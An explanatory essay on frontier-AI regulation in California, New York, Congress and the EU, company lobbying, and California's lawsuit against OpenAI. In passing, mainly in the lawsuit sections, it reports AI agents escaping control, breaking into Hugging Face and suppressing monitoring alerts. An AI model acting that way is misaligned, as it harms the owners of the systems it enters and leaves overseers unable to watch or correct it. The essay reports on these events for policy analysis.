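### California's first attempt

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and, from January 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

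OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, the AI safety bill that California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. OpenAI's Jason Kwon argued that frontier AI was a matter for the federal government and that a state law could drive companies out of California. Meta worried about its liability for models whose weights anyone can download and alter. Anthropic first asked Wiener to weaken the bill, mainly by dropping a new state agency and the power to penalise developers before any harm occurred. After he made many of these changes, the company wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk supported the bill, although it would have bound his company xAI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of how risky their uses were.

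Kwon's preference for a federal law was reasonable in principle, but Congress was not close to passing one, so in practice it meant having no law for years. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, outside auditors would already have been checking the leading developers for months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The auditors might still have missed the danger, because their main job would have been to check whether each company followed its own plan.

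### Laws without an auditor

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed that September and took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and protects employees who report serious dangers. A violation can cost up to $1 million. An earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. Instead, developers only have to disclose the extent to which they used outside assessors.

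New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, went through a similar change. Its author, Alex Bores, dropped an audit requirement before the legislature passed it. The law allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the final vote. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or an agreement with the federal government. Both companies welcomed the RAISE Act once Governor Kathy Hochul had agreed to bring it close to California's law. By then, supporting these laws meant little change for either company, because both already published frameworks and neither law provided for inspections of their offices.

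OpenAI and Anthropic have also supported two California bills on AI certifiers and auditors. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers that volunteered, and would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405 concerns a state register of AI auditors. Both ideas could help build a competent auditing profession, which AI lacks. But a register does not oblige developers to hire anyone on it, and a company might want certification out of self-interest, for the legal protection.

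Illinois passed its own frontier AI bill, SB 315, in 2026. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, members of Congress released a national proposal soon afterwards.

### Money for and against

Companies and their investors have also paid to influence who writes the rules. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund that supports a single national AI policy and opposes most state regulation. It reported raising $125 million by the end of that year. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million of their own money. The fund made Bores, who was running for Congress, its main target and planned to spend "many millions" on advertisements against him, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

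In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates of both parties who favour AI safeguards. By around the same time, Meta had put about $65 million into its own political committees, mostly to influence state elections.

| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Political funds, to early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mild approval after amendments | Endorsed it before it passed | $20 million to a group that favours safeguards |
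| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked for other agreements to count as compliance | None from the company, $25 million from its president and his wife to a group against most state rules |
| Google | Opposed | — | — |
| Meta | Opposed | Called it a positive step once signed | About $65 million to its own committees |
| xAI | Musk in favour | — | — |

A dash marks a position or gift without a reliable source.

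Anthropic could easily afford $20 million, so the enemies it made with the gift are better evidence of its will than the amount. The company was paying to defeat candidates whom powerful investors and some of the president's allies supported, in the same month that the government cut it off as a supplier. Brockman's gift is weaker evidence about OpenAI, since he gave it as an individual. Still, when a company's president funds a campaign against a politician who wrote a safety law, legislators have reason to be cautious about the company's calls for regulation.

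### One national rule, or none

Much of the lobbying has been about pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state ones. In March 2025 OpenAI suggested that the federal government should shield AI companies from state rules if they voluntarily cooperated with it. That June, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging senators to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Amodei publicly called that ban too blunt. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, and a second attempt, attached to a defence bill, also failed, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) recounts.

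President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The privacy group EPIC replied that a president cannot cancel state laws by himself, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

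The White House also lobbied against state bills directly. In February 2026 it told the leader of Utah's senate that a Republican's frontier AI bill was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had passed a House committee with no votes against it but died in the senate. So AI companies were not the only reason binding rules failed.

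Companies have a legitimate complaint about fifty sets of state rules. Matt Schruers heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon. At a December debate described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), he said the industry wanted a consistent national approach, not pre-emption for its own sake. He pointed out that conflicting requirements weigh most heavily on small companies. But a single national standard could be as strong as the state laws it replaces or require almost nothing.

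On 9 September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules, which went well beyond its 2025 offer of voluntary cooperation. But it did so two months after its agents' break-in and just after California had opened an investigation, so the push shows how the company acts under pressure. OpenAI now accepts that the law should require its rivals to submit to checks, although its June blueprint would still have left release decisions to each developer.

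### Where the FRONTIER Act stands

Congress does have a serious bill. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft covering many kinds of AI policy. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to undergo outside audits twice a year, and it would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build models.

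Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the bipartisan AI draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would preempt so much state law. A safety group told Roll Call (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

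The sponsors then split the draft into eleven bills and introduced the safety provisions on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, describes duties that grow with the size of the developer. They would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Large developers would have to publish and follow a framework. The very largest would also have to hire independent verification organisations to continually assess their management, monitoring and precautions.

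A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license these verifiers, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026). Licensing would partly solve a problem with the White House Accord, which lets each company choose its own auditor. Companies would still hire the verifiers, but a verifier that was too lenient could lose its licence.

The bill also contains something close to grounding. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use upon finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". Covering internal use is important because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model OpenAI had never released. However, the government would bear the burden of proof, whereas in aviation the manufacturer does.

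The FRONTIER Act had not become law by December. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and said the bills might reach a full House vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Democrats then won majorities in both chambers in the midterm elections, and Trahan began to rewrite the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on to her changes and that she might go ahead without him.

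Any bill that this Congress doesn't pass will lapse in early January and have to be reintroduced. The version introduced in July would give the under secretary 180 days to write the minimum requirements for frameworks and the licensing rules for verifiers. If that version became law on the first day of the new Congress, the requirements and rules would be due in about July 2027. None of the three speakers at the December debate expected comprehensive federal legislation within a year.

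Trahan's rewrite will make the companies' motives easier to judge. Her original bill would have barred states from imposing new risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting duties on developers. Her new proposal would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. A company that mainly wanted its rivals held to a decent minimum could accept the new version, though it might dislike the extra paperwork. If a company supports the original bill and opposes the new one, relief from strict state laws was probably a large part of what it wanted.

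### Who benefits from a rule?

Some critics suspect that developers ask for regulation to keep competitors out. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, warned against letting companies use safety fears to lobby for rules that create an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). David Sacks had made a similar charge against Anthropic.

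Ferguson's worry has a sound economic basis. If complying with a law costs every covered developer $10 million a year, that is 2 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, but about 0.014 per cent for one with $70 billion. Established companies can also spare senior staff to advise on the technical standards, and may steer those standards towards methods they already use.

But the main bills exempt small companies, so a start-up would pay nothing until it became large or trained an unusually big model. The incumbents also disagree with one another. Meta can afford auditors as easily as anyone, yet it has spent heavily on politics and opposed SB 1047. If the rules simply protected established firms from competition, Meta should have wanted them too. Meta may differ because it releases some models' weights, and rules that hold a developer responsible for later use would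 burden that practice more than Anthropic's sales to businesses.

A company can profit from a rule that also protects the public, as airlines did when a government licence reassured their passengers. Legislators don't need to establish whether Amodei is acting out of self-interest to address the risk that rules will shield large companies from competition. They can keep small firms exempt and stop the largest from writing the standards alone.

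The opposite suspicion is that companies adopt voluntary measures to avoid compulsory ones. OpenAI's 2025 proposal openly offered cooperation in return for protection from state laws. The Accord involves no such bargain, but it may still help to delay legislation, even if companies join it sincerely. President Trump has repeatedly rejected sweeping legislation in favour of what he called "tremendous self-policing", and he can cite a signed pledge in support of that position.

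A company could show that it sincerely wants binding rules by asking Congress to make the Accord's auditor and board committee compulsory for every large developer. This would cost a sincere company almost nothing, since it has already agreed to pay for both.

### Europe's stronger powers

The European Union already has the kind of rule that American companies say they want from Washington. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, and order its developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market.

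A developer can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by following the EU's code of practice. The code's safety chapter calls for independent outsiders to evaluate the riskiest models before release. A developer may skip this step if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched for a qualified evaluator without finding one. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act.

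| Rule | Outside check | Largest penalty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Yearly audit from 2026 | 10 per cent of the computing cost of training, for a first violation | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | None required, but the developer must disclose any it used | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | None required | $1 million, then $3 million | Applies from January 2027 |
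| FRONTIER Act | Licensed verifiers for the largest developers | — | Not passed |
| EU AI Act | Outside evaluators for the riskiest models under the code, with exceptions | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable since August 2026 |

Three per cent of $70 billion is $2.1 billion, or 2,100 times California's largest penalty for a single violation of SB 53. Even OpenAI or Anthropic would have to take a fine of that size seriously. But the Commission has had its powers for only a few months, and the maximum fine won't deter companies that doubt the Commission will impose it.

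### California sues OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* calls it the first suit by a state specifically over the cyberattacks. Bonta used two older and broader kinds of law rather than SB 53, whose threshold for reporting an incident the break-in had not met.

The first claim is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it developed and tested its models, and that it let its agents enter other people's systems without permission. The second claim is that the testing was a public nuisance, meaning something that harms or endangers a considerable number of people. The state argues that the possible harm to businesses, institutions and internet users outweighs any social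 value of the unsafe testing.

The complaint relies heavily on what OpenAI reported. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the company told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, though Bonta's phrase "80 known incidents" could suggest otherwise. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he also cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and its finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

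Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it gained through unfair competition, give up the resulting profits and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the penalty would be $400,000. OpenAI takes in that much roughly every three minutes at its reported revenue.

A court could count violations very differently. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under the same law and a related one on false advertising, because it treated each misleading communication about a medical product as a separate violation. The requested order to change practices may still matter more than the penalties. If Bonta wins, a judge could supervise how OpenAI tests its models, which no American authority does now.

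According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to target one company for a problem that all the leading developers had found. It pointed to its published reports, strengthened safeguards and cooperation with Bonta's office. OpenAI is right that its rivals lost control of agents too. Katz (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, reports that Bonta said in September he was also looking at Anthropic. But it is reasonable to start with OpenAI, because hundreds of its agents took part in the most serious known attack. No court has decided whether OpenAI broke the law.

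The suit may also affect what other companies say about safety. If a court agrees that OpenAI's assurances were deceptive, voluntary safety promises will be partly enforceable, because a developer that breaks one could face a fraud claim. That would make the promises more reliable, but it would also give lawyers a reason to advise making fewer of them, since a developer that has published almost nothing about its precautions is much harder to accuse of deception.

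Bonta sued OpenAI despite the state's financial interest in the industry. California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an August report cited in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The investment helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. An enforcement agency with less political independence might have hesitated to restrain companies the state depends on this much.

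### The federal inquiry

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that the news came one day after the companies signed the Accord. The New York Post said the inquiry had been under way for months, so the FTC cannot have opened it in response to the signing.

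The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and Baker Botts expects it to compel executives to testify and companies to hand over documents. That is more than the outside experts at OpenAI or the members of Congress who wrote to Anthropic could do. Keith (2026) reports in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the agency has not said whether it has found any violation or what it might do about one.

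Ferguson's position is consistent but incomplete. He opposes new rules that might protect incumbents and wants to enforce existing laws strictly. However, consumer law mostly applies after a company has deceived or harmed someone, and it cannot specify what evidence a developer needs before training a dangerous model.

### What law has changed so far

Compulsion has most clearly affected what companies disclose. Bonta's office began its investigation by early September and later served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. The complaint then put the number of OpenAI's losses of control at more than 80, far more than most of the public had heard about. Fifteen states had also jointly demanded transparency from the company, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office. On 16 September,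 as these demands grew, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents and promised to lean towards openness even when it was unsure that an incident mattered. The timing suggests that the investigation had some influence, although the company also faced pressure from the press and Congress.

Law has also made one of OpenAI's internal checks harder to remove. OpenAI needed approval from the attorneys general of California and Delaware to restructure in 2025. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta's approval came with a binding agreement on safety and security, including a committee to review each model. Delaware's attorney general said that the committee could stop a release. The same committee will receive Transluce's full report. OpenAI had set up the committee before the agreement, but can no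 longer quietly abolish it.

It is harder to attribute the pauses of 2026 or the use of embedded evaluators to law. OpenAI stopped training after its own agents had escaped, and Anthropic let METR criticise its risk reports well before the summer. OpenAI announced its four assessors on the day California sued. Those agreements must have taken weeks to negotiate, so the suit itself cannot have prompted them, but the investigation that preceded it could have made the company more willing to sign.

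Companies can change the law too. Colorado passed an AI act in 2024 that dealt mainly with discrimination by automated systems, and both xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled and before xAI had to comply, the state replaced the act with one based on giving people notice. EPIC said the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements. Musk had supported SB 1047 two years earlier. Someone can consistently want rules against catastrophe and object to rules about discrimination, but of these two positions, Musk's company spent money only on the second.
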